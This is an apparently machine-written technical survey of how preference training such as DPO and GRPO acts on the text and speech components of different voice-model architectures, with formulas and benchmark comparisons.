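# Where preference training acts in voice models: text module, speech decoder or a single speech-token model

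## How voice models are built and what preference training changes in them

A voice assistant answers spoken questions aloud, using a language model to choose the words. Language models get much of their manner, including what they decline to help with, from preference training, a late stage of training that uses comparisons between answers. A person or another model judges which answer is better, and training shifts the model towards it. Researchers developed this method mainly for text. A spoken answer also has a sound, and voice models differ in how much the parts that produce the words and the sound overlap. The same judgment of an answer can therefore change the part that picks the words, the part that makes the sound, or both.

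### Speech tokens

A language model predicts the next symbol in a sequence, choosing from a fixed list. For text, the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce sound this way, the model needs symbols for sound. An encoder cuts a recording into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more integers. Each integer points to an entry in a codebook, a learned list of sound patterns. These integers are speech tokens, and a decoder turns them back into audio.

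Moshi, a voice model from the laboratory Kyutai, uses an encoder that produces 12.5 frames a second, each covering 80 milliseconds (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). Each frame consists of eight tokens, one from each of eight codebooks with 2,048 entries. One codebook carries mostly linguistic content. The other seven carry acoustic detail, each encoding the error left by the one before it. This gives 100 speech tokens a second, compared with only three or four text tokens a second for English speech.

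Suppose a user asks "How many legs does a spider have?" and the assistant replies "A spider has eight legs." The reply lasts about two seconds. It takes some six to eight tokens as text and 200 as Moshi's speech tokens. Speech tokens come at a fixed rate, so a pause takes as many as a syllable of the same length, and they also have to record the voice, pitch and pace, which text leaves out. Other encoders use fewer tokens. *Towards Efficient Speech-Text Jointly Decoding within One Speech Language Model* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses one that produces about 25 tokens a second, or 50 for the spider reply, which is still several times as many as the text.

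Speech tokens can hold words as well as sound, so they don't divide neatly from text tokens. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts speech tokens into three generations. The first kept what the speaker said but lost most of the voice. *Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025), for instance, uses a set of 501 such units at 25 a second. The second generation compressed sound faithfully but represented content weakly. The third, which includes Moshi's tokens, puts content in the first codebook, which then behaves approximately like a text token. Défossez and colleagues rely on this in Moshi's ordinary training, where they weight an error on the content codebook a hundred times as heavily as an error on any acoustic one.

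### One question through four designs

A cascade chains three separate models. Speech recognition transcribes the recorded question, a text language model writes "A spider has eight legs.", and speech synthesis voices that line. *WavChat*, a survey of the field by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), traces the earliest prototype to AudioGPT, which used ChatGPT as its language model. The language model determines the words, and the synthesiser can change only how they are pronounced. Only text passes between the models, as *TASTE2* (2026) notes, so a worried or amused tone in the question never reaches the language model. This also makes a cascade easy to align, because developers can do all of the alignment at the text level, as Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*. Most practical systems are still cascades, according to *Discourse-Aware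 Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026).

In a thinker-talker model, an audio encoder converts the user's speech into vectors and feeds them directly to the text module, called the thinker, without transcribing the speech first. The thinker writes the answer as text tokens. The talker, a connected speech decoder, turns the answer into speech tokens, and a small network converts those into a waveform. In the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, the talker receives both the text and the thinker's internal vectors for that text. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the talker no longer receives the vectors for text, but it still receives the text itself, plus features of the audio and images in the conversation. The team gives two reasons for the change that matter for alignment: the text tokens carry effectively the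 same information as the vectors, and the looser connection lets an outside module, such as a safety filter, intervene on the text before the talker voices it.

The thinker determines the words. At each step, it takes its own earlier text tokens as input, but not the talker's speech tokens. The talker behaves much like a speech synthesizer, though according to *STITCH* (2025) its output may differ slightly from the text.

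An interleaved model uses one network to generate both text and speech. It takes in the encoded question and produces a run of text tokens, then a run of speech tokens, then text again, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Wu, Hu and colleagues report that GLM-4-Voice alternates 13 text tokens with 26 speech tokens. The words of the spider reply would all fit into the first run. For longer replies, designers choose a ratio that keeps the text ahead of the speech, so the text tokens determine the words here too. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes both interleaved and thinker-talker models as treating the text as a script.

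The text plays a different role in the two designs, though. In an interleaved model, the speech tokens already emitted are part of the context for the next text token, so sound can influence later words. The text also ends long before the speech does, so a model with a fixed ratio of one text token to two speech tokens has to fill the remaining text slots with padding. In 3,000 samples, Wu and colleagues counted almost three padding tokens for each real text token.

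The labels can also overlap. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the talker interleaves text and speech in a single stream, but a separate thinker writes the answer.

A parallel model generates text and speech in the same step. Moshi, for example, receives the user's speech as one stream of tokens, eight per 80-millisecond frame, and generates its own text and speech as two more streams. In each frame, a large network called the Temporal Transformer processes everything so far and produces one text token. A smaller network, the Depth Transformer, then produces the frame's eight speech tokens one after another. While the user is still asking a question, the text stream holds padding and the speech tokens decode to near silence. Padding remains common during the answer because a word usually takes more frames to say than it has text tokens. In English conversation, padding makes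 up about 65% of the text stream.

In such a model, whether the text or the audio stream fixes the words depends on their relative timing. Défossez and colleagues show that when the text runs ahead of the audio, it determines the speech, as in speech synthesis. When the audio runs ahead, the text becomes a transcript of sound the model has already generated. In conversation, Moshi uses no shift between the streams, so the text token comes before the audio only within each step.

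Textless models such as GSLM and AudioLM use only speech tokens and generate audio that continues an audio prompt. The same tokens determine both the words and the voice, so preference training has no separate text to act on.

Developers often use "end-to-end" loosely for every design except the cascade. Ji and colleagues reserve the term for models that do not rely on text as the central intermediary. The Qwen reports apply it to models in which a thinker module generates the answer as text and a talker module voices it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) argues that some speech models with that label behave internally like speech recognition followed by a text model. Writing about turn-taking, Lu and colleagues object that a single cascaded/end-to-end axis hides where in the system a decision happens. The objection also applies to preference training, where the designs differ in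 which tokens enter the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and which parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the networks) training can change.

### DPO and GRPO

Two methods recur in work on voice models. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, write both out for models that produce text and speech, and the notation here largely follows theirs. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs:

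$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\gamma \Delta)\big]$$

$$\Delta = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that sets how steeply the loss responds.

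$\Delta$ measures how much wider the gap between the two answers is in the model than in the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap in favour of $y^+$. As the gap for a pair widens, that pair has less effect on further training.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has the model produce fresh answers during training and scores them:

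$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\Big]$$

$$J_i = \sum_{t=1}^{|y^{(i)}|} \min\!\Big(\rho_t^{(i)}\hat{A}^{(i)},\ \text{clip}\big(\rho_t^{(i)}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon\big)\hat{A}^{(i)}\Big)$$

For each $x$ the model samples $G$ answers, $y^{(1)}$ to $y^{(G)}$, and $|y^{(i)}|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. $J_i$ is the sum of those tokens' contributions. A judge or a rule gives each answer a reward $R^{(i)}$. The advantage $\hat{A}^{(i)}$ measures how that reward compares with the group's, and is usually the reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, four answers with rewards of 5, 3, 3 and 1 get advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

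The ratio $\rho_t^{(i)} = \pi_\theta(y_t^{(i)} \mid x, y_{<t}^{(i)}) / \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t^{(i)} \mid x, y_{<t}^{(i)})$ compares the current probability of token $t$, given the tokens $y_{<t}^{(i)}$ before it, with its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the parameters that generated the sample. The function $\text{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ for a small $\epsilon$, and $\min$ takes the smaller of the two products, which discourages large changes to the model based on one batch of samples. $\mathbb{E}$ is again an average, here over conversations and sampled answers. $\text{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers is from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

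GRPO is the more demanding method for speech because the model's spoken output has to be judged during training. Wu and colleagues at Kyutai note that this typically requires either human listeners, which is impractical at scale, or a speech recogniser that runs throughout.

### Which tokens enter the loss, and which parameters move

Both formulas treat an answer as one sequence $y$. In a voice model that sequence has two kinds of token. A model builds an answer token by token, so the probability of the whole is a product, and its logarithm is a sum. Chen and colleagues group the terms of the sum by type:

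$$\log P_\theta(y^T, y^S \mid x) = \ell^T + \ell^S$$

$$\ell^T = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P_\theta(y_k^T \mid c_k^T), \qquad \ell^S = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \log P_\theta(y_k^S \mid c_k^S)$$

$P_\theta$ is the model's probability, $y^T$ is the text sequence of $L$ tokens, and $y^S$ is the speech sequence of $M$ tokens. $\ell^T$ is the sum over text tokens and $\ell^S$ is the sum over speech tokens, with $k$ as the token's position in each sequence. Each $c$ is the context the design makes available for one token, such as earlier tokens in an interleaved stream or the thinker's output in a talker. The equation holds for all designs that emit both kinds of token, because only the contexts differ.

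Put this into DPO and the gap splits too, into $\Delta = \Delta^T + \Delta^S$. The gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters, becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\sigma(-\gamma\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \Delta^T + \nabla_\theta \Delta^S\big)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the gradient with respect to $\theta$. The two kinds of token pull separately inside the last bracket, but they share the factor in front. If the speech tokens alone already separate a pair, $\Delta$ is large, the factor shrinks, and the text tokens learn little from that pair even when the judge's complaint was about the words.

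In GRPO, the split between text and speech tokens appears in the sum over $t$, where every token of an answer has the same advantage. The spider reply in Moshi has 25 text slots, most of them padding, and 200 speech tokens. If the judge marked the answer down because it gave the number as six, all 225 tokens receive the same penalty for that one wrong word.

So a developer first has to choose which sums to train on. Keeping both applies the preference judgment to the whole answer, while keeping only the text sum gives a masked preference loss. In interleaved and parallel models, speech tokens left out of the loss remain in the context of later text tokens.

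The developer also chooses which parameters to train, within the limits set by the model's design. If the developer freezes none of them, the loss on each kind of token can update the following parts.

| Design | Loss on text tokens can move | Loss on speech tokens can move |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The text language model | The synthesiser, if it works with speech tokens |
| Thinker-talker | The thinker | The talker, and the thinker through any vectors it passes on |
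| Interleaved | The shared network | The shared network |
| Parallel (Moshi) | The Temporal Transformer | Both Transformers |

For any of these entries, a developer can limit what training changes by freezing parts of the network, or by training only small added matrices and leaving the original weights alone. Wu and colleagues at Microsoft use added matrices in their supervised training.

A frozen part of a voice model can still behave differently when the parts that feed it change. In Moshi, a single layer on top of the Temporal Transformer produces the text token, so a text-only loss sends no gradient to the Depth Transformer. But that loss changes the Temporal Transformer's output, which the Depth Transformer takes as input. A frozen talker that receives a thinker's internal vectors is also affected when the thinker changes. An interleaved model is the most exposed, because a text-only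 loss adjusts the same weights that generate its speech tokens. Conversely, having to produce speech can lower the accuracy of the model's own text, a drop known as the output-mode gap. In a cascade, a frozen synthesiser voices any given sentence exactly as it did before the language model changed.

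## Training only the text module: cascades and frozen language models

The simplest way to align a voice assistant is to align a text model and then add speech recognition and synthesis. Developers collect comparisons of written answers and run DPO or GRPO on the language model. They leave the speech components unchanged, so the loss includes no speech tokens. *MTVA-Bench* (2026) tests the language model inside a voice agent through the same kind of interface it has in production. The model receives the caller's turns as transcripts and returns text and tool calls, which are structured requests to other software such as a delivery scheduler. It receives no information about pronunciation, background noise or delay, and neither does a judge who compares answers using the same transcripts.

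A product's name may not reveal that it is a cascade. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) calls any product a cascade if its tool calls come from a text model reading a transcript, even if the vendor describes the interface differently.

### From the spoken question to the spoken answer

In a cascade, speech recognition runs before the language model, so its errors change the model's prompt. One commonsense question in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* involved a mountie at a subway. The recogniser transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and the language model answered New York City instead of Toronto. Preference training can do little about such errors unless the developer includes garbled transcripts in the training data and rewards answers that ask the caller to repeat. Errors in names and codes matter most in practice. Across the cascades in *EVA-Bench*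 (2026), accuracy in transcribing key entities correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. Cascades with accuracy below 70% completed 37% of tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

The language model then answers the transcript as it would answer typed text. Its wording, facts and decision to refuse carry over to the spoken reply because no later component changes them. In *DuplexCascade*, Yang, Fujita and Sudo (2026) connected a speech recogniser to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a text-only model that was therefore aligned entirely in text. The combined system refused 97% of the harmful requests in VoiceBench, a collection of spoken questions and instructions. This figure is based on the model's text output, before speech synthesis.

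Speech synthesis can still get the words wrong. In *EVA-Bench*, most speech errors were substituted, missing or confused characters in items such as confirmation codes, and a caller who hears the wrong code can't tell from context that it's wrong.

The transcript leaves out the user's tone, so preference pairs can't teach the language model to respond differently to "I'm fine" from a cheerful speaker and from one in tears. Preference training also can't correct the tone of the reply, because no gradient reaches the synthesiser. A judge may prefer the text "I'm sorry to hear that", but the synthesiser may still read it too brightly. The timing of the reply usually depends on a separate voice activity detector, which treats the user's turn as over after a stretch of silence.

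Developers can extend what text training affects by converting more of the conversation to text. *X-Talk* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade in which extra models recognise emotion and describe background sound, and the language model receives those descriptions as text. The language model can also set the emotion of the synthesised voice with a tool call. The experiments measure only delay, so they don't show that the replies suit the user's mood any better.

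DuplexCascade does something similar for timing. Every 0.6 seconds it passes the latest piece of the transcript to the language model, which outputs a control token indicating, for example, that the user is still speaking, has finished or is interrupting. Yang and colleagues taught the model these tokens by supervised training on 50,000 text dialogues cut into short pieces, with no audio. They didn't use preference training, but a preference loss could act on these tokens as on any others.

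### Freezing the language model inside a connected system

A cascade leaves the aligned model unchanged by keeping it separate from the speech parts. A developer can also leave it unchanged by freezing its weights and connecting the speech parts to its internal vectors. *Freeze-Omni* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with the same Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

On the input side, they first trained a speech encoder to recognise speech. They then connected it to the frozen language model through a small adapter, and trained the encoder and adapter until the model could transcribe speech from the encoder's vectors. Finally, they froze the encoder and adapter too and trained only a prompt embedding, a set of adjustable vectors placed before each question, so that the model would answer the speech rather than transcribe it. Qwen2-7B-Instruct itself generated the target answers, so even this step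 pushed the system towards what the aligned model would have written.

A speech decoder learned to read text aloud from about 3,000 hours of text paired with synthetic speech. Another module then learned to pass the decoder information from the language model's internal vectors. When the decoder chose among its five most likely tokens at each step, this module cut the character error rate of the speech from 5.0% to 3.7%.

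Freeze-Omni scores 53.9% on TriviaQA, while its language model scores 63.9% when given the questions as text. The gap on Web Questions is much smaller, at 44.7% and 45.1%, but the TriviaQA result makes it hard to accept Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the system is as intelligent in speech as its language model is in text. They scored the output text, so the speech decoder can't have caused the ten-point gap. The language model's weights are the same in both cases, and the difference is that Freeze-Omni receives the questions as speech.

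Yang and colleagues give a broader comparison on VoiceBench, with three systems that use this same language model. They ran the two cascades themselves and took Freeze-Omni's scores from earlier work.

| System with Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Overall | Following instructions (IFEval) | Multiple-choice science (OBQA) | Refusing harmful requests (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cascade | 69.66 | 51.29 | 72.09 | 97.12 |
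| DuplexCascade | 65.41 | 43.38 | 56.04 | 99.04 |
| Freeze-Omni | 55.20 | 23.40 | 30.98 | 97.30 |

Refusals were almost unchanged in all three, but Freeze-Omni got less than half the plain cascade's score for following instructions. So some effects of text alignment carry over better than others. This may be because a refusal needs only the gist of the request, whereas an instruction about format or length depends on details that the encoder may blur. That explanation is a guess, but the scores do show that behaviour can change even when the weights are frozen. Training DuplexCascade to handle fragments of conversation also lowered its score on the science questions by 16 points, even though all its training data was text.

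In *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025), Xiang, Zhao and colleagues attached a speech encoder to four language models and fine-tuned each in two ways. On spoken input, the resulting models performed about 25% worse on average than the original models did on text. About 9 points of that drop came from fine-tuning, which lowered performance even on text, and about 16 came from the difference between spoken and text input. Freezing the language model prevents the first loss but not the second, which was larger in these experiments.

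PRIME-Speech avoids much of this problem by starting from a model that already accepts speech. In *Preserving Speech-to-Text LLM Capabilities in Speech-to-Speech Generation*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) froze a version of Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, including its speech encoder, and added only the ability to speak. At each step, the internal vector from a layer about two-thirds of the way up the frozen network continues through the remaining layers, which produce a text token as before. The same vector also goes to a new decoder with about two billion parameters, which combines it with the previous text token and recent speech tokens to produce up to four new speech tokens.

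In the notation used earlier, the probability of an answer becomes

$$P(y^T, y^S \mid x) = P_{\text{bb}}(y^T \mid x)\; P_{\text{aud}}(y^S \mid y^T, H^{\text{mid}}; \theta_a)$$

Here $P_{\text{bb}}$ is the frozen model's distribution over text, $P_{\text{aud}}$ is the new decoder's distribution over speech tokens, and $H^{\text{mid}}$ is the sequence of vectors from the middle layer. During generation the decoder can use only the text produced so far. Training changes only $\theta_a$, the decoder's parameters. The first factor doesn't contain $\theta_a$, so a loss on speech tokens can't change the text. It doesn't contain $y^S$ either, so speech already generated can't influence later words, whereas in an interleaved model it can.

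The text results support this. On BigBench-Audio, a set of spoken reasoning questions, the original model scored 66.5 and PRIME-Speech's text scored 66.2. Transcripts of its speech scored 63.4. Hu and colleagues also trained two variants on the same data, adding small matrices to the language model that let its behaviour change. The training was meant only to add a voice, but the variants' text scores were about 13 points lower, at 53.8 and 53.0. Freezing may not explain all of that difference, because the variants also generate speech differently.

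None of these scores separately measures refusals or manner, which preference training shapes most directly. Since the speech encoder was part of the original model, any weakness in that model's alignment on spoken input remains. The voice was learned by imitating speech from a commercial synthesiser, and Hu and colleagues do not claim more expressive delivery.

### Answers written for the page

Text-only training can also produce answers that people don't want to listen to, because the model learns what reads well if judges compare answers as text. Readers can skip parts of a long answer or use a numbered list to find the third step, but listeners have to take everything in order. Headings and bullet marks have no sound, and a formula that is clear on a screen may have no obvious spoken form.

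In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with more preference training, also on text. Japanese is a hard case because its written and spoken styles differ so much in politeness and sentence endings. Their model takes speech as input and writes text for a separate synthesiser.

They drew preferences from three collections. For the first, SpeechPref, annotators had listened to synthesised English answers and chosen between them, and the team translated the result. For the other two, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and a larger language model scored them from 0 to 100 for suitability as speech. They describe the filter in detail for one of these, InstructS2S-200K. If the best answer scored below 90, they dropped the prompt. Otherwise the best answer became the preferred one,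 and another answer counted as rejected only if 1.5 times its score was still lower than the best score. With a best score of 90, a rejected answer had to score below 60. The filter therefore leaves only pairs with an obvious difference in style.

The training loss mixed DPO with ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

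$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised loss, and $w$, between 0.5 and 0.99, sets the balance. Higher values of $w$ generally gave better spoken style, which suggests that the model learned more from the contrast with written answers than from imitation.

A language model graded answers to 34 prompts from 1 to 5, where 3 means correct but in written style and 4 means natural spoken Japanese. The original model averaged 2.91. Preference training alone raised the average to 2.97, and an instruction in the system prompt to use spoken style alone raised it to 2.94. Combining the two raised it to 3.44. On 36 similar prompts where the responses were graded as written answers, preference training lowered the average from 3.97 to 3.78.

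The first gain is negligible, at two grade points across the whole test. Training alone shortened the average answer from 326 words to 302, the prompt alone to 66, and both together to 78. The prompt accounted for nearly all of the shortening, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that without the training it cut too much. The combined result is encouraging but rests on 34 prompts, and the model that scored the training answers also rewrote the test's reference answers, which a native speaker then listened to and corrected. Although SpeechPref was based on listening, the training loss was still computed only on the text. Another option, Think-Verbalize-Speak, leaves the written answer unchanged and produces a spoken version in a separate step.

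### The case for cascades, and the reply

Open connected models don't consistently give better answers than a good cascade. Xiang and colleagues cite an especially wide gap on VoiceBench, where the recogniser Whisper plus Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.06 and LLaMA-Omni, a connected model, scored 37.51. They also cite scores on URO-Bench of 78.13 for a cascade and 48.28 for Freeze-Omni, both using the same language model, but warn that URO-Bench scores transcripts of the speech, which may favour cascades. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), assembled pipelines completed about 69% to 71% of one set of tasks in simulated phone calls, against 64% for Gemini 2.5 Native Audio and 43% for Nemotron. *From Text to Voice* (2026) found that models ranked differently on tool calls from one benchmark to the next, and concluded that architecture alone doesn't determine the ranking.

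Cascades also held up better in noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the stronger cascade in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on tasks that need only a transcript. The models that took audio directly lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks, sentiment and commonsense questions.

The usual objection to cascades is that they lose vocal cues. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaPlex*, call this loss inevitable and say that it makes dialogue less natural. But direct access to audio doesn't guarantee that a model uses those cues. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, a cascade working from transcripts identified emotions in television dialogue 51.8% of the time, while three open models with access to the sound did so 30.2% to 43.6% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the cascade on emotion and recognised sarcasm more often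 (68.1% against 60.0%). So the cues can help, but the open models in that test mostly failed to use them.

The sound of the reply is a stronger argument against cascades. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports automatic naturalness scores of 4.32 for Qwen3-Omni and 2.66 and 2.41 for two cascades on translations out of English. The benchmark tested translation rather than conversation. Qwen3-Omni also generates text before speech, so part of its lead may come from a better speech decoder, and a cascade can adopt a better synthesiser.

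Delay depends heavily on the components. With components that process speech as it arrives, X-Talk began replying to English questions in 272 to 610 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues exclude from these figures the 500 milliseconds of silence the system waits for before treating a turn as finished. With a recogniser that starts only once the recording is complete, the delay after a one-minute question rose to 3.7 seconds. Freeze-Omni, a connected system, takes about 1.2 seconds in realistic use, its developers estimate.

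DuplexCascade is slower than Moshi, the parallel model described earlier, in natural turn-taking, at 1.72 seconds against 0.27. But Moshi's speed comes with more interruptions. It started talking in about 98% of the pauses where the user hadn't finished, while DuplexCascade did so in 6% of these pauses in synthetic speech and 22% in recorded conversations.

Service-Duplex-Bench, by Roy and colleagues, compares several designs on 50 customer-service roles with seven questions each, such as whether the agent has the right Social Security number on file, or whether it can start a health plan this afternoon when enrolment takes 48 hours. GPT-4o graded the answers. Gemini averaged 4.73, PersonaPlex 4.48, Freeze-Omni 4.02, Qwen2.5-Omni 2.76 and Moshi 1.75. Freeze-Omni's large lead over Moshi could be mistaken for evidence in favour of frozen text models.

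The comparison can't support that reading, because the systems have different language models and training data. PersonaPlex has Moshi's architecture and started from Moshi's weights, but training on about 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue, most of it customer service, raised its score to 4.48, compared with Moshi's 1.75, and put it above Freeze-Omni. The language model can matter just as much. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, a cascade with Qwen2.5-7B beat the open speech model Ultravox by nine points on commonsense questions. When the cascade used Ultravox's own language model, their error rates were statistically indistinguishable.

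Human listeners rated Moshi's dialogue as more natural than Freeze-Omni's on the customer-service questions, 2.83 to 2.38 out of 5, even though Moshi's answers were much worse. On general questions they preferred Freeze-Omni, 3.51 to 3.11.

PersonaPlex's gain in role-playing is weak evidence of how well it is aligned, and Roy and colleagues leave alignment to future work. Freeze-Omni scored 97 on the harmful requests in VoiceBench. On the same requests, Yang and colleagues measured 8 for the released PersonaPlex and list 44 for Moshi.

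## Training the thinker and the talker separately

Freezing a language model preserves its alignment but doesn't improve the voice. In its thinker-talker models, the Qwen team trains both modules after pretraining, using separate data for each. The thinker learns to write good answers, and the talker learns to read text aloud without mistakes.

### The training stages in Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni

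| Model | Module | Post-training stages, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Thinker | Instruction tuning |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Talker | Continuing speech in context; DPO; fine-tuning on particular voices |
| Qwen3-Omni | Thinker | Light instruction tuning; distillation from larger text models; reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3-Omni | Talker | Large-scale speech training; further training on cleaner data and longer contexts; DPO; fine-tuning on particular voices |

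In Qwen2.5-Omni, only the talker receives preference training. The thinker learns to imitate target answers in written, spoken, visual and mixed conversations, and the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* describes no stage that compares the thinker's answers with one another.

The talker first learns to continue speech in a large collection of dialogues with spoken replies. Some of that data contains wrong labels and mispronounced words, which leads the talker to produce speech that doesn't match its text. DPO is meant to correct this. For each text, the team ranks good and bad versions of the generated speech by word error rate and by how often the pauses fail to fit the punctuation.

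Both versions in a pair voice the same text, and the talker's training rewards fidelity to that text, whether or not it is true. If the thinker writes "A spider has eight legs" and one version comes out as "A spider has eight eggs", one word in five is wrong, a word error rate of 20%, so the other version is preferred. If the thinker had mistakenly written "six legs", a clear reading of "six" would still be preferred to a garbled one.

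DPO lowered the talker's error rate on Seed-TTS-Eval, a standard test of speech synthesis, from 1.70% to 1.42% in Chinese and from 2.72% to 2.33% in English. On a set of difficult sentences, the rate fell from 7.97% to 6.54%. The team tested the talker on prepared texts because it lacked suitable tests of conversational speech, so the figures show that the talker reads text aloud more accurately but are little evidence that its replies improved. The team then fine-tuned the talker on particular speakers, so the last training to affect the voice was imitation, not preference training.

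Qwen3-Omni's thinker gets much more training. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, it first goes through a short round of instruction tuning, followed by distillation from larger Qwen3 text models. The thinker is first trained to reproduce the larger models' answers. It then generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards a larger model's. The last stage is reinforcement learning with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to the whole answer rather than to each token.

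In this stage, fixed rules set the reward for mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check. For everything else, a language model sets the reward, comparing the answer with a reference answer where there is one. The questions can be spoken, but the thinker outputs text, so the language model judges the answer without hearing it. This stage therefore shares the problem described in the previous section, that answers are written to be read rather than heard.

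The Qwen3-Omni team describes the model's text abilities as on par with those of its text-only counterpart, but the standard version scored lower on the three tests that the team groups as alignment tasks: 81.0 against 84.7 on following instructions, 80.6 against 86.0 on creative writing, and 82.6 against 85.5 on a broader writing test. It scored higher on competition mathematics, with 65.0 against 61.3. The added abilities seem to have slightly weakened the skills that preference training usually targets.

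On the instruction-following part of VoiceBench, which uses spoken instructions, the score rose from 53.5 in the previous generation to 77.8. The thinker is also much larger and has a new audio encoder, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-Omni adds a stage to the talker's training before DPO. This stage uses high-quality recordings to reduce the hallucinations caused by noisy data in the first stage. In Qwen2.5-Omni, DPO served that purpose. The preference pairs for DPO now come from multilingual speech, with the aim of making output stable across languages. The team doesn't specify how it ranked these pairs. It probably used a measure such as word error rate, since the stated aim is still stability, but only the Qwen2.5-Omni report confirms such a measure.

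### What the talker receives from the thinker

The Qwen2.5-Omni team gave its talker both the text tokens and the thinker's internal vectors, for separate reasons. A talker that starts before the sentence is finished has to choose a tone early, and the vectors contain hints of what is coming. If a reply opens with "I have some news about your application", the words so far fit good and bad news equally well, but the vectors may already indicate which is coming. The vectors are less useful for pronunciation because they place words with similar meanings close together even when the words sound nothing alike, so the talker uses the text tokens to determine which word to say.

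Qwen3-Omni's talker no longer receives the thinker's vectors for text. Instead, it works from the text of the earlier conversation and the current reply as it arrives. The team kept the thinker's audio features as an input because some tasks need them. In speech translation, for example, the talker may have to preserve the original speaker's voice and intonation.

The team lists safety filters, retrieval and function calling as ways to change the words before the talker speaks them. The filters would have to work on text that is already streaming. A retrieval system could replace an outdated train time with the current one, and the talker would read the corrected sentence as if it came from the thinker. If the talker also received the thinker's internal vectors, it would get the new sentence with vectors for the old one. The two modules can also have different system prompts, so a developer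 can ask for brief answers in the thinker's prompt and a calm voice in the talker's.

The team's claim that the vectors add effectively nothing to the text tokens is plausible for words already written. But the argument about tone depended on the vectors containing hints about words still to come, which the claim doesn't address. Without the vectors, Qwen3-Omni's talker has to infer the tone from the conversation and the words so far.

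The change also limits how a loss on speech can reach the thinker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the gradient could flow back through the vectors that the thinker passes to the talker, although the report doesn't specify whether the thinker's weights were updated during the talker's DPO. In Qwen3-Omni, the talker receives text as discrete tokens, which pass no gradient, so the gradient could flow back only through the audio and image features.

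The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (April 2026), the newest in the series, describes a model that keeps the two modules but changes how the talker coordinates words with sound. The Qwen team blames much of the instability and unnatural delivery in real-time speech generation on the mismatch between the numbers of text and speech tokens. Its solution, ARIA, aligns text and speech units dynamically during the reply, and the team reports steadier speech and better intonation with little added delay. In the earlier models, the team used DPO on the talker to reduce instability, which it is now addressing through the model's design.

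### A thinker that also writes speaking instructions

If the thinker passes only text to the talker, that text must include any information about how the reply should sound. *JoyAI-Talker* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com that works this way. Its thinker estimates the user's age, gender and emotional state from their speech and reasons about how to reply. It then writes the answer, preceded where appropriate by a plain-language instruction on how to say it, such as softly and slowly. It can also place tokens for ten vocal events, such as a laugh or a sigh, at exact points in the text. The talker follows the instruction and tokens as it speaks the answer, always in the same voice.

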